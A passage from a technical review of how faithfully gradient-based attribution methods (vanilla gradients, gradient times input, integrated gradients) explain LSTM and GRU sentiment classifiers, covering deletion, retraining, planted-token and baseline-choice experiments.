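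The lowest-ranked words for "very positive" in Arras, Montavon and colleagues' study show the same pattern. The ten with the lowest gradient scores included "into", "that", "a" and "of", while the ten with the lowest LRP scores included "wrong", "forgettable", "predictable" and "nonsense".

A low gradient norm suggests that a word has little influence, and deleting such words did have little effect, so the −18 doesn't mean that the norms were wrong about the network. To test an unsigned score fairly, we could delete its lowest-scored words and check that the prediction stays the same. In correctly classified sentences, an unsigned score is at a smaller disadvantage. Some words with large norms support the true class and others oppose it, so the effects of deleting them partly cancel out.

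### Integrated gradients on an LSTM

Arras, Osman and colleagues left out integrated gradients because it had done worse than other methods in two earlier comparisons. In one, it did worse than contextual decomposition, which splits an LSTM's calculation into the part due to a chosen word and the rest. In the other, by Poerner and colleagues, it did worse than LRP. But gradient times input also scored lower than both methods in the 2019 test, with 66 against 92 for contextual decomposition and 97 for LRP, so integrated gradients could still be the better of the two gradient methods.

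Ancona and colleagues tested gradient times input and integrated gradients on a sentiment LSTM. They trained it on IMDB reviews cut off at 500 words, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, embeddings of 32 numbers and a hidden state of 64. It reached 87.3% accuracy, the same as their nearly linear feed-forward network. They scored each word by adding up the signed scores of its embedding entries. They left out vanilla gradients because those scores have no sign.

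Their test checks whether the scores of a group of words add up to the effect of removing the whole group. A method satisfies what they call *Sensitivity-n* if, for every set $A$ of $n$ words,

$$\sum_{t \in A} S_t = f(x) - f(x_{A \to 0})$$

where $x_{A \to 0}$ is the text with all the words in $A$ set to zero. Occlusion satisfies this for $n = 1$ by definition. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline satisfies it when $A$ contains every word, because of completeness. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they tested can satisfy the condition for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly, since one number per word can't record how words interact.

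They therefore measured how close each method came. For each review and each $n$, they drew 100 random groups of $n$ words and calculated the correlation between the groups' summed scores and the actual changes in output when those words were removed. They averaged the correlations over 1,000 reviews, with $n$ running from one to about 80% of the input. Because the groups are random, a method's scores don't affect which words are removed. Correlation ignores scale, so a method whose scores are all a quarter of the right size gets the same result as it would if they were the right size.

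Ancona and colleagues plot the correlations but don't say whether gradient times input or integrated gradients did better on the LSTM. In all their experiments, occlusion became less accurate as the groups grew. They also ran LRP on the LSTM, but Arras, Osman and colleagues consider that result inconclusive because the implementation used ordinary gradients at the gates.

In a deletion test on a handwritten-digit classifier, the ranking of the methods depended on the number of pixels removed. Removing the pixels that occlusion scored highest changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing those that integrated gradients scored highest had changed it more. Tests that stop after three words may therefore favour methods that consider each word in isolation.

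### Texts unlike anything in training

Without "fun" and "tedious", the example sentence reads "The fight scenes are but it grows". The network has probably never processed anything like this, so its prediction may change because the text is strange, even if the missing words contributed little to the original prediction. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues concede that some of their shortened sentences are syntactically broken. Random deletion also produces broken text, so comparing against it removes part of the problem. But random deletion mostly removes common words like "the", while a good method removes adjectives and verbs, and these deletions may affect the network differently.

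Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, provide some evidence that unfamiliar inputs are only a minor problem for deletion tests on sentiment LSTMs. They computed integrated gradients for an LSTM trained on SST, then added increasing amounts of noise to make six versions of the scores, from intact to fully noisy. A sound test should rank these versions from least to most noisy. Plain deletion did this almost perfectly at every share of deleted words from 5% to 95%. On an image classifier, with heatmaps from another method, it ranked the versions in nearly the reverse order, so unfamiliar inputs can badly distort a deletion test in other settings. Still, telling good scores from noisy ones is easier than ranking two methods that both work fairly well.

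Zheng and colleagues propose fine-tuning a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs, then masking no more of each input during the test than during fine-tuning. This corrected the order on images, but the order for the sentiment LSTM was already correct.

### Retraining after masking

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove and retrain, or ROAR. It removes the highest-scored features from every example in the dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Incomplete examples are familiar to the new model because it was trained on them. If accuracy still falls further than after random removal, the removed features must have contained useful information.

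If accuracy doesn't fall further, the result is harder to interpret. When a review calls a film "great" and also says that the reviewer "liked" it, the retrained model can still predict the sentiment from "liked" after "great" is removed. The scores may have been accurate for the original model, but ROAR can't confirm it.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) addressed this with a recursive version of ROAR in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They mask 10% of the words in each text, retrain the model, compute new scores on it, mask another 10%, and so on. Once "great" is gone, a faithful method should give "liked" a high score, and the next round will mask it. On artificial data with four interchangeable informative features out of 16, the recursive version matched the ideal order of removal, while ordinary ROAR did not.

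Madsen and colleagues applied the test to BiLSTMs with attention trained on two-class SST and on IMDB. They explained the logit of the true class and used 50 steps and a zero baseline for integrated gradients. Like Denil and colleagues, they took gradients with respect to one-hot word vectors. This gives the same scores as the embedding-based definitions for gradient times input and integrated gradients, but not for vanilla gradients. There, the L2 norm runs over the whole vocabulary, so a word's score depends on how the output would change if a small amount of any word were added at that position.

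To summarise the results, they compare performance after masking by a method, $p(r)$, with performance after random masking, $b(r)$, where $r$ is the share of words masked:

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - b(1)\big)\,dr}$$

A method no better than random masking scores 0. A method that immediately brought performance down to the level of a fully masked text would score 100%. The averages over five training runs were:

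| Dataset | Vanilla gradient (L2 norm over the vocabulary) | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 7.6% | 28.0% | 37.8% | 15.7% |
| IMDB | 3.1% | 28.4% | 32.5% | 29.8% |

Gradient times input and integrated gradients both did far better than vanilla gradients, which were barely distinguishable from random masking on IMDB. Integrated gradients beat gradient times input on both datasets. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly on SST but not on IMDB.

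However, in a second experiment that masked one word at a time and stopped after ten, Madsen and colleagues found that integrated gradients was the worst method on IMDB. Their IMDB reviews average 181 words, so ten words are about 6% of a review, less than the first step of the main experiment. The ten-word result is more relevant to someone who looks only at the few darkest words in a heatmap of a long review.

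The order also doesn't carry over to other tasks. When the same kind of network was used to detect diabetes from health records, vanilla gradients scored 57.4% and integrated gradients only 11.4%. Madsen and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients is rarely worth the extra computation. That is a fair summary of their eight datasets, but integrated gradients was the best of the gradient methods on the two sentiment datasets in the main experiment.

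### Is a retrained model still the same model?

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that retraining evaluates a type of network on a task, and can't establish whether a heatmap is faithful to a particular trained network. This is a serious limitation for anyone checking a classifier already in use. Suppose a classifier relies on an actor's name, and a faithful heatmap highlights it. After we mask the name and retrain, the new classifier can learn to use the adjectives instead, so accuracy hardly drops and the faithful heatmap scores poorly. Conversely, a heatmap of informative adjectives could score well even if the original classifier had ignored them.

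Retraining can also leak the label. If a method scores words for the true class, masking the top-scored words may remove "bad" from negative reviews but leave it in positive ones. The retrained model can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that this can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more. The leak probably affects signed scores most, since a gradient norm tends to be large for "bad" in both kinds of review. The leak therefore can't easily explain why the signed methods beat vanilla gradients.

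*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR is also consistently biased towards blurry heatmaps. The equivalent for text might be scores that spread from a word to its neighbours, but it is unclear whether this would affect the comparison of gradient methods on reviews.

Training the classifier to handle masks from the start avoids retraining it after every round. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this by masking words during fine-tuning, and reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets. People can then test the same classifier that they use. The experiments used a Transformer, but one could in principle train a GRU or LSTM this way. The method doesn't help with an existing classifier, because adding masks to its training would change it.

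### Recent criticisms of deletion scores

Deletion scores also depend on what replaces the deleted features. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that, in image classifiers, replacement values that remove information more effectively also push the input further from the training data. For text, the options include using a zero vector, using a mask token and cutting the word out. Arras, Osman and colleagues got similar results from zero vectors and cutting in the BiLSTM they tested.

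Comparing deletion scores between networks is riskier than comparing methods on one network. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the highest and lowest possible scores depend on the model, and proposes rescaling by those limits. A drop of 0.2 on a BiGRU and a drop of 0.3 on an LSTM could each be the best possible result for that network. The scale from random deletion to occlusion partly solves this, but occlusion does not always give the best deletion order.

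Some tests use each word's score as its probability of being kept or removed, instead of removing a fixed number of words. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method with higher scores on average keeps more of the text, so it can look better without ranking the words any better. They raise all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For instance, squaring scores of 0.8 and 0.2 lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.34 but keeps their order. The scores must lie between 0 and 1, so anyone testing gradient times input or integrated gradients this way must first decide how to handle negative scores.

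Even a technically sound test may measure the wrong property. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that two common measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after deleting the selected words (higher is better), and sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else (lower is better). The rankings can conflict when, for example, a review calls a film "awful" twice and either mention is enough for the network. Selecting one "awful" gives the best possible sufficiency, because that word alone preserves the prediction, but a comprehensiveness of zero, because deleting it changes nothing.

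They argue that the choice between such measures depends on what the explanation is supposed to claim. Deleting words is an appropriate test of the claim that the network would have predicted something else without them. To test whether a few words were enough for the prediction, we need to keep those words and delete the rest.

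## Which method finds the right words when the answer is known?

Deletion tests have no right answers to compare a heatmap with. Some researchers have therefore built texts or tasks in which they know, or can reasonably infer, which words the network has to use. Hao did this with LSTMs that had hand-set weights, but the method also works for networks that learn their weights from data. In most tests of this kind on sentiment classifiers, gradient times input and integrated gradients both clearly beat vanilla gradients. The better of the two varied with the network, the length of the text and the number of words that carried the evidence.

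### Sentences from different reviews

Poerner and colleagues compared the gradient methods with the test they also used for the decomposition behind REAT. Each text mixes ten sentences from different Yelp reviews, and a method gets a hit if its top word comes from a review of the predicted class. For example, when the network classifies a text as positive, the top word "recommend" is a hit if its sentence came from a positive review.

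The test included a BiGRU and a BiLSTM, each with 75 hidden numbers per direction and about 96% accuracy on ordinary Yelp reviews. For gradients of the logit, the share of hits over roughly 7,550 mixed texts was:

| Scoring | BiGRU | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Vanilla gradient (L2 norm) | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Norm of the average gradient | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Gradient times input | 0.88 | 0.81 |
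| Integrated gradients | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Random scoring does well because most words in a mixed text come from reviews of the predicted class.

The dot product mattered much more than the integration. Using the dot product instead of the norm raised the share of hits by between 0.13 and 0.27, while averaging the gradients along the path changed it by between −0.04 and 0.10. Most of these texts contain evidence for both classes, and the norm doesn't distinguish between the two kinds. The norm of the average gradient was about as good as random scoring, much like the integrated gradients of Du and colleagues on their word test. This similarity makes it more likely that Du and colleagues left out the multiplication by the input.

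On the BiGRU, vanilla gradients did worse than random scoring by 0.08 (standard error at most 0.006). The word with the largest gradient must have come from a review of the other class more often than chance, possibly because a negative word in a mostly positive text tends to have a larger gradient than any of the positive words.

Gradient times input scored 0.04 higher than integrated gradients on the BiGRU and 0.04 lower on the BiLSTM. Both gaps are well above the sampling error, but each comes from a single trained network. Integrated gradients' lead on the BiLSTM also depends on which output the methods explain. With gradients of the probability, the two methods tied at 0.84 there, and gradient times input led 0.92 to 0.86 on the BiGRU.

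Poerner and colleagues suggest that plain gradients suit GRUs because a GRU's state stays between −1 and 1, where tanh and the sigmoid are nearly linear. This explains the result only partly, because the next tanh receives a weighted sum of all the entries of the state plus the new word, and that sum can be far outside this range.

They also ran the test on posts from 20 newsgroups, which the networks classified by topic. Random scoring got about 0.2. Gradient times input reached 0.79 on the BiGRU but only 0.59 on the BiLSTM. They had attributed the poor BiLSTM result to saturation from large cell values, which integration should correct, but integrated gradients reached only 0.60, compared with 0.79 for LRP on the same network. They suspect that 50 integration steps were too few. Checking whether the scores added up to the change in the output would have shown whether they were right.

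The main objection to the test is that a sentence's origin is an imperfect guide to what the network used. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that a positive review can contain negative or neutral sentences. The network can also misread a word, as Du and colleagues' LSTM did when it treated "terribly" as negative even in praise. If such a network called a mixed text negative because of a "terribly" from a positive review, a faithful method would rank that word first and score a miss.

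Poerner and colleagues argue that these exceptions make the absolute figures unreliable but leave comparisons between methods valid. Their argument is convincing for the large gap between the norm and the dot product, which appears on both networks. It is less convincing for a gap of 0.04, because a few percent of the texts may have the wrong answer and the two methods may choose different words in them.

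This test has an advantage over deletion because it keeps every sentence intact, although the text as a whole makes little sense. It also checks only the top-scoring word, so a heatmap with wrong scores for every other word could still get a perfect result.

### Finding the subject of a verb

Sentiment often depends on single words, so Poerner and colleagues chose a grammar task that requires the network to carry information across a sentence. In "the children with the telescope are home", the verb is plural because "children" is plural. They trained a one-directional GRU and a one-directional LSTM, each with a hidden state of 50 numbers, to predict from the preceding words whether the next verb would be singular or plural. Both were right about 99% of the time on Wikipedia sentences.

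When the network predicts correctly, the top word should be the subject. The share of sentences in which it was, again for gradients of the logit, was:

| Scoring | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Always the last word before the verb | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vanilla gradient (L2 norm) | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Norm of the average gradient | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Gradient times input | 0.81 | 0.73 |
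| Integrated gradients | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The dot product again helped more than the integration, but the integration now helped in every comparison, by 0.05 on the LSTM and by 0.09 or more on the GRU. This fits the earlier point that a word the network stores reliably can have almost no gradient, since the network has to keep "plural" in memory until it reaches the verb. The benefit is less reliable on the LSTM, where integration lowered the result from 0.74 to 0.68 with gradients of the probability.

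Vanilla gradients did worse than a rule that always picks the last word. The rule does well because the subject comes directly before the verb in two thirds of the sentences. Any method that favours late words therefore scores higher on this test than it should.

Poerner and colleagues also looked at wrong predictions. If a network wrongly predicts a singular verb after "the children with the telescope", the likely cause is "telescope", so they checked whether the top-scoring word was a noun with the predicted grammatical number. On the GRU, it was in 42% of errors for gradient times input and 54% for integrated gradients. On the LSTM, it was in 46% for both. Vanilla gradients reached 9% on the GRU and 19% on the LSTM, compared with 12% for random scoring. Even the better methods pointed to a suitable noun only about half the time, which is a reason for caution when using heatmaps to find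 out why a classifier went wrong.

But the right word may not be a noun. In "few if any events in history are", "few" is a good clue that the verb will be plural, so a faithful heatmap that ranked it first would fail the test.

A similar test on a much larger LSTM gave a different result. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* used a three-layer LSTM with 162 million parameters, trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. The choice of verb depends on more than whether the subject is singular or plural. After "At the polling station people", for instance, "polling station" makes "vote" more likely than "sing". The study therefore replaced the output layer with one that predicts only singular or plural, so that the gradients would reflect only that choice. A method passed if the noun it scored highest had the predicted grammatical number.

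On 1,448 newspaper sentences, gradient times input passed 45% of the time, below the roughly 53% expected from random scoring. The L2 norm of the plain gradient passed 68% of the time and integrated gradients 82%. The norm also beat gradient times input on the study's three other datasets, although the main text describes the norm as much worse. In this network, multiplying by the embedding made the results worse unless the gradients were averaged along a path. The study did not test the norm of the average gradient, so we can't tell how much the multiplication added to integrated gradients.

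A second check in the same study replaced nouns with others of the same number or gender, which should leave the pattern of scores unchanged. Scores before and after the replacement correlated at 0.70 to 0.80 for integrated gradients and 0.45 to 0.53 for gradient times input. Consistency is only weak evidence of faithfulness, since a method that always highlighted the last word would be perfectly consistent.

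The study gives reason not to apply results from one model size to another. The sentiment classifiers in this report, with a single recurrent layer and at most a few hundred hidden units, are closer to the networks that Poerner and colleagues used. But the reversal shows that the dot product's advantage is a finding about small networks, not a general rule about LSTMs.

### Planting the evidence

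In all of these tests, the researchers inferred the right answer from language. Bastings and colleagues made sure of it by teaching a classifier an artificial rule. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a rule that links invented tokens to a label.
2. Copy random reviews, insert the tokens at random positions and set each copy's label according to the rule. Adding the copies to the original data makes it 20% larger.
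3. Train one network on the enlarged data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Test both networks on new texts that all contain the planted tokens. The first should be almost perfect and the second should do no better than guessing.
5. Apply each method to the first network and check whether the planted tokens get the highest scores.

They used three rules. In the simplest, a single token determines the label, with "#0" for one class and "#1" for the other. In the second, these tokens determine the label only if another special token appears in the same text. In the third, both "#0" and "#1" appear, and whichever comes first determines the label. For the rules with two tokens, they also inserted one token alone into some of the original reviews without changing the label, to discourage a network from relying on a single token.

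The BiLSTMs that Bastings and colleagues trained passed both checks. On the texts with planted tokens, those trained on the original data were 50% accurate and those trained on the enlarged data were at least 99.8% accurate, so the tokens must have determined their predictions. Planting the tokens lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by at most 0.6 percentage points. The researchers also ran a version in which the planted rule always contradicted the review's original label, and got very similar results.

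They measured precision, the share of the $k$ highest-scoring words that are planted tokens:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{planted}(x)|}{k}$$

Here $D$ is the set of test texts, and $k$ is 1 for the first rule and 2 for the other two. In the table, integrated gradients explains the logit using a zero baseline.

| Dataset and rule | Random | Vanilla gradient (L2 norm) | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
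|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, one token | 0.06 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST, token in context | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| SST, ordered pair | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| IMDB, one token | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

All three methods found a single decisive token almost every time, even in long IMDB reviews. Having unsigned scores didn't make vanilla gradients less accurate here, because there was no comparably strong evidence for the other class. When there were two decisive tokens, vanilla gradients typically found one and missed the other.

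Gradient times input was slightly better than integrated gradients on the short SST sentences but failed badly on one IMDB rule. Its precision there was 0.35, so it found an average of 0.7 of the two planted tokens per text, and in at least 30% of the texts neither token was among its top two words. Integrated gradients was also much more precise for the same rule on a third dataset, of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, where its precision was 0.95 and that of gradient times input was 0.68.

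A second measure, the mean rank, gives different results. It is the average number of words one has to go through, from the highest score down, to find all the planted tokens. For the token-in-context rule on IMDB, it was 22 for vanilla gradients, 118 for integrated gradients, 161 for random scoring and 212 for gradient times input. With random scoring, finding a single token took 120 words, which implies that the texts average about 240 words. Gradient times input must therefore often have placed one of the two tokens near the bottom of the ranking, probably with a strongly negative score.

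Because a norm has no sign, vanilla gradients can't rank an influential word low by giving it a negative score. Someone who reads down a list of words sorted by gradient times input could miss half of the rule, though a heatmap that shows strongly negative words in a second colour might still reveal it. Bastings and colleagues did not rank words by the absolute value of gradient times input, which would have tested whether negative scores were hiding influential words.

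Mean rank also separates methods with nearly equal precision. For the ordered pair on IMDB, gradient times input and integrated gradients had precisions of 0.81 and 0.80, but their mean ranks were 24 and 97. Integrated gradients tended to place the tokens it missed much further down the ranking than gradient times input placed its own misses.

The right answer is somewhat uncertain for the rules with two tokens, because every text in the artificial test set contains both. A network that used only "#0" or "#1" and ignored the token that is supposed to activate them would still get 100% accuracy. The single tokens in the training reviews discourage this shortcut, but neither of the two checks can detect it. If the BiLSTM did rely mostly on one token, then finding only that token would be faithful, and the precision of 0.50 for vanilla gradients would be less of a failure. Measuring accuracy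 on texts with just one of the tokens would resolve the question.

The results also come from only one training run per setting. The models were BiLSTMs with an attention layer, so the results may not apply to classifiers that use only the final states.

### Do planted tokens resemble real evidence?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that the planted-token method is important because it provides a controlled ground truth about what the model relies on, which human labels can't. But the planted tokens are unnatural evidence. They appear in a sixth of the training texts, are always right when the rule applies, and override everything else in the review. Words like "tedious" and "fun" are less reliable, and their effect is combined with that of the words around them. A method could therefore find a token that determines the classification by itself and still divide the credit badly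 among ten words that each contribute a little.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) make this objection in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* and offer a more realistic alternative. They replaced actors' names in IMDB reviews so that a "good" actor appeared only in positive training reviews and a "bad" actor only in negative ones. When reviews with these names made up 0.3% of the training data, switching to the bad actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, and switching to the good actor's name lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. The names therefore influenced the predictions but did not decide all of them.

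When 1% of the training data contained the names, the model misclassified every review in which the actor's name was associated with the wrong class. So a rare planted cue can almost completely determine the model's prediction, and Bastings and colleagues, who planted cues in a sixth of the data, probably used far more than necessary. Eshuijs and colleagues also varied how reliably the names predicted the label. When only 80% of the reviews with an actor's name had the matching label, the wrong name still reduced accuracy by 4 percentage points.

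The experiment used GPT-2, a Transformer, so it doesn't rank the gradient methods for recurrent classifiers, but the same data would work for a GRU or LSTM. For each review, one could measure how much the output changes when a neutral name replaces the actor's, then check whether the actor's name gets larger scores in reviews where the output changes more. This would test the size of the scores as well as their order, and the text would stay natural.

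### Adding and subtracting numbers

Arithmetic has an answer that no one can dispute. Arras, Osman and colleagues trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers hidden in a sequence. Each step of the sequence is a vector with two entries. At two random steps, $a$ and $b$, the first entry contains a number to use and the second is zero. At all other steps, the first entry is zero and the second contains a random number to ignore. A short sequence could look like this:

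$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The network should output 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 in the addition task and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 in the subtraction task. Correct scores would be 0.9 for the first number, 0.5 (addition) or −0.5 (subtraction) for the second, and zero everywhere else. Subtraction, unlike addition, depends on the order of the inputs, so the LSTM has to use its gates to store which number came first.

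The LSTMs had only one hidden unit and 17 weights. Arras, Osman and colleagues trained 50 of them for each task, kept only networks that had learned the task almost perfectly, and tested the methods on sequences slightly longer than those used in training. In the addition task, gradient times input, occlusion, LRP and contextual decomposition all gave nearly perfect scores. The averages for subtraction were:

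| Method | Correlation with first number (ideal 1) | Correlation with second number (ideal −1) | Share of total score on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |
| LRP | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% |
| Occlusion | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% |

So gradient times input can handle a task that depends on order, at least in a tiny LSTM. Occlusion's result shows that a good deletion score doesn't guarantee a good result elsewhere. Arras, Osman and colleagues suggest that zeroing a number disrupts the network because every training sequence contained two numbers. If so, occlusion correctly measured how the network reacts to a missing number, but we can learn little from that about how it subtracts.

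The paper omits the results for vanilla gradients because the method did poorly. Poor results were almost inevitable, because a network that adds up the first entries of all the steps is equally sensitive to each of them, so the squared norm of the gradient would be the same at every step. Multiplying by the input solves the problem because the first entry is zero at the irrelevant steps. In a sentiment classifier, however, the embedding of an irrelevant word like "the" is full of nonzero numbers, just like the embedding of "tedious".

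The experiment did not include integrated gradients, which would match gradient times input on a perfectly linear network. But the straight path from a zero baseline passes through numbers with absolute values below 0.5, and the training sequences contained only numbers with absolute values between 0.5 and 1. A trained LSTM might respond differently to the smaller numbers, which would affect the scores.

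Arras, Osman and colleagues say that a method must pass this task to be trusted on harder problems, but that passing is not enough. The right output is a linear function of the two numbers, which is the most favourable case for a method that relies on a single gradient. A method that passes may still fail on a sentiment LSTM with saturated gates or overlapping evidence. When the same researchers deleted words from film reviews, gradient times input did much worse than LRP.

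### Agreement with a linear model

A linear classifier needs no attribution method, because each word has a fixed coefficient. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, used such coefficients as a reference for LSTM word scores. They trained an LSTM and a logistic regression on two-class SST, and another pair on Yelp. The LSTMs reached accuracies of 87.2% on SST and 95.4% on Yelp, and the logistic regressions reached 83.2% and 94.3%. They then measured the correlation between the LSTM's scores for words in the validation set and those words' logistic regression coefficients. On Yelp, they used only reviews of up to 40 words.

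| Method | SST | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 |
| Occlusion | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Decomposition of Murdoch and Szlam | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 |

Integrated gradients did much better than gradient times input on both datasets. On SST, it came close to contextual decomposition, the method Murdoch and colleagues were introducing.

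Part of gradient times input's deficit may come from scaling, though. Murdoch and colleagues took the gradient of the probability for this method, so the factor $y(1-y)$ makes scores much larger in undecided reviews than in confident ones. This lowers a correlation computed across reviews even if the order within each review is perfect. For integrated gradients, they removed such differences by dividing the scores in each review by their standard deviation, but they describe no such correction for gradient times input.

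Murdoch and colleagues settled on the rescaling and a baseline of full stops for integrated gradients only after long experiments and discussions with the method's creators. Even so, numerical problems made the scores unusable for about 6% of the Yelp reviews, which they left out.

Arras, Osman and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They consider the comparison inadequate because the logistic regression ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can take into account. For example, "favorite" has the same strongly positive coefficient wherever it appears, but an LSTM may have learned to treat it differently in "used to be my favorite". A faithful score would then not match the coefficient. Most words probably have the same general tendency in both models, so a very low correlation is a bad sign. But a perfect correlation would also be suspicious, because the LSTM is more accurate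 and must be doing something that the logistic regression can't.

Gradient times input did better than integrated gradients in a second test in the same paper. SST has sentiment labels for phrases as well as whole sentences. Murdoch and colleagues looked for phrases that made up between one third and two thirds of a review and had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. They scored each phrase by summing the scores of its words, and measured how well these sums separated positive phrases from negative ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The results were 0.74 for contextual decomposition, 0.61 for gradient times input, 0.58 for occlusion and 0.33 for integrated gradients. The decomposition of Murdoch and Szlam, which had agreed best with the linear model on Yelp, got 0 because it tended to score negative phrases higher than positive ones.

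Integrated gradients gave a negative score to 87% of the positive phrases. A general shift towards negative scores can't fully explain this, because with a shift alone, positive phrases would still score higher than negative ones and the separation would stay high.

The phrase labels have the same weakness as the coefficients, since people assigned them without considering the rest of the sentence. When a sentence begins with praise and ends in disappointment, an LSTM may overwrite much of the praise, and a faithful method would then give the opening a score near zero. Murdoch and colleagues treat it as an error when a method fails to mark "favorite" as positive in "used to be my favorite". It is an error only if the word made the LSTM's output more positive, which they could have tested by replacing "favorite" with a neutral word and rerunning the network, as Du and colleagues did with "terribly".

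## How much do the baseline, the number of steps and other settings matter?

Murdoch and colleagues had to experiment at length to find settings that made integrated gradients work well on their LSTMs, and Du and colleagues left most such settings out of their paper. These choices can matter as much as the choice of method. When Bastings and colleagues looked for planted tokens in a BiLSTM, the choice of baseline changed the precision of integrated gradients by up to 0.28, and the choice of reduction changed the precision of vanilla gradients by up to 0.75. Going from 100 to 1,000 integration steps made almost no difference.

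### The baseline

A baseline should stand for missing information, but a recurrent classifier still processes a text of all-zero embeddings. With $x_1 = 0$ and $h_0 = 0$, a GRU's first update is

$$h_1 = (1 - \sigma(b_u)) \odot \tanh(b_g)$$

which is zero only if the biases $b_g$ are zero. The state then keeps changing, so the output depends on how many zero vectors the text contains. Take a single unit whose update gate stays at 0.9, whose candidate stays at tanh(0.5) = 0.46, and whose state adds to the logit gap with a weight of 2. An all-zero text of five words gets a 59% probability of being positive, and one of 40 words gets 71%. If a real 40-word review has a logit gap of 2.0, its integrated gradients add up to only 1.1, because the empty text already accounts for 0.9.

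Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the output at the baseline is near zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the whole output. With two classes, zero is the right target for the logit gap but not for the probability, where the neutral value is 0.5. They add that the baseline should also contain no signal. A text in which "fun" and "tedious" cancel out would be a poor baseline, because the scores would partly describe those two words. They justify zero vectors by arguing that training leaves unimportant words with short embeddings. This argument is weaker for networks like Du and colleagues' SST classifiers, which kept their word2vec embeddings fixed.

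Two alternatives are the unknown-word vector, which replaces words outside the vocabulary, and the padding vector, which fills up short texts to a common length. For the rules with two planted tokens, the precision of integrated gradients on the BiLSTM's logit was:

| Baseline | SST, token in context | SST, ordered pair | IMDB, token in context | IMDB, ordered pair | Toxic comments, token in context | Toxic comments, ordered pair |
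|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Unknown word | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Padding | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

No baseline is best in every case, and the choice of baseline can change which method scores higher. On SST with a token in context, gradient times input had a precision of 0.76, which is higher than integrated gradients with a zero baseline but lower than integrated gradients with the unknown-word vector as the baseline. Each figure comes from one training run, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

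The unknown-word vector might be expected to work as a baseline in this BiLSTM because Bastings and colleagues trained the network with word dropout. This replaced a tenth of the words with that vector, so the network learned to classify texts with missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the same reasoning to choose a mask token as the baseline for a model that learns by filling in masked words. A GRU trained without word dropout may rarely have processed its unknown-word vector.

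Evidence from Transformers is no more consistent. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) found that integrated gradients improved greatly on sentiment models when the baseline was a mask token instead of the padding token. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, compared four baselines on a model that rates how goal-directed a text is, and the mask token did slightly worse than the other three. They chose zero embeddings, partly because the output at that baseline was closest to zero at most text lengths. The deletion tests may explain some of this disagreement. According to *Back to the Baseline*, the ranking of methods depends heavily on what replaces the deleted features, and a test that inserts mask tokens may well favour scores that use the mask token as their baseline.

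For a recurrent sentiment classifier, zero embeddings are a reasonable default if the output at that baseline is close to neutral for texts of the same length. If the network was trained with word dropout, the unknown-word vector is worth trying as a second baseline. Words that score high with both baselines are safer to rely on. Any markers for the start and end of the text should stay in the baseline, as they did in Sundararajan and colleagues' translation system, so that they score zero.

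### Where is zero?

Gradient times input has no baseline to set, but it also measures from zero, since it estimates the effect of shrinking a word's embedding to the zero vector. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, show why this is a problem. Suppose we add the same vector $m$ to every input and subtract $Wm$ from the biases of the first layer. Then

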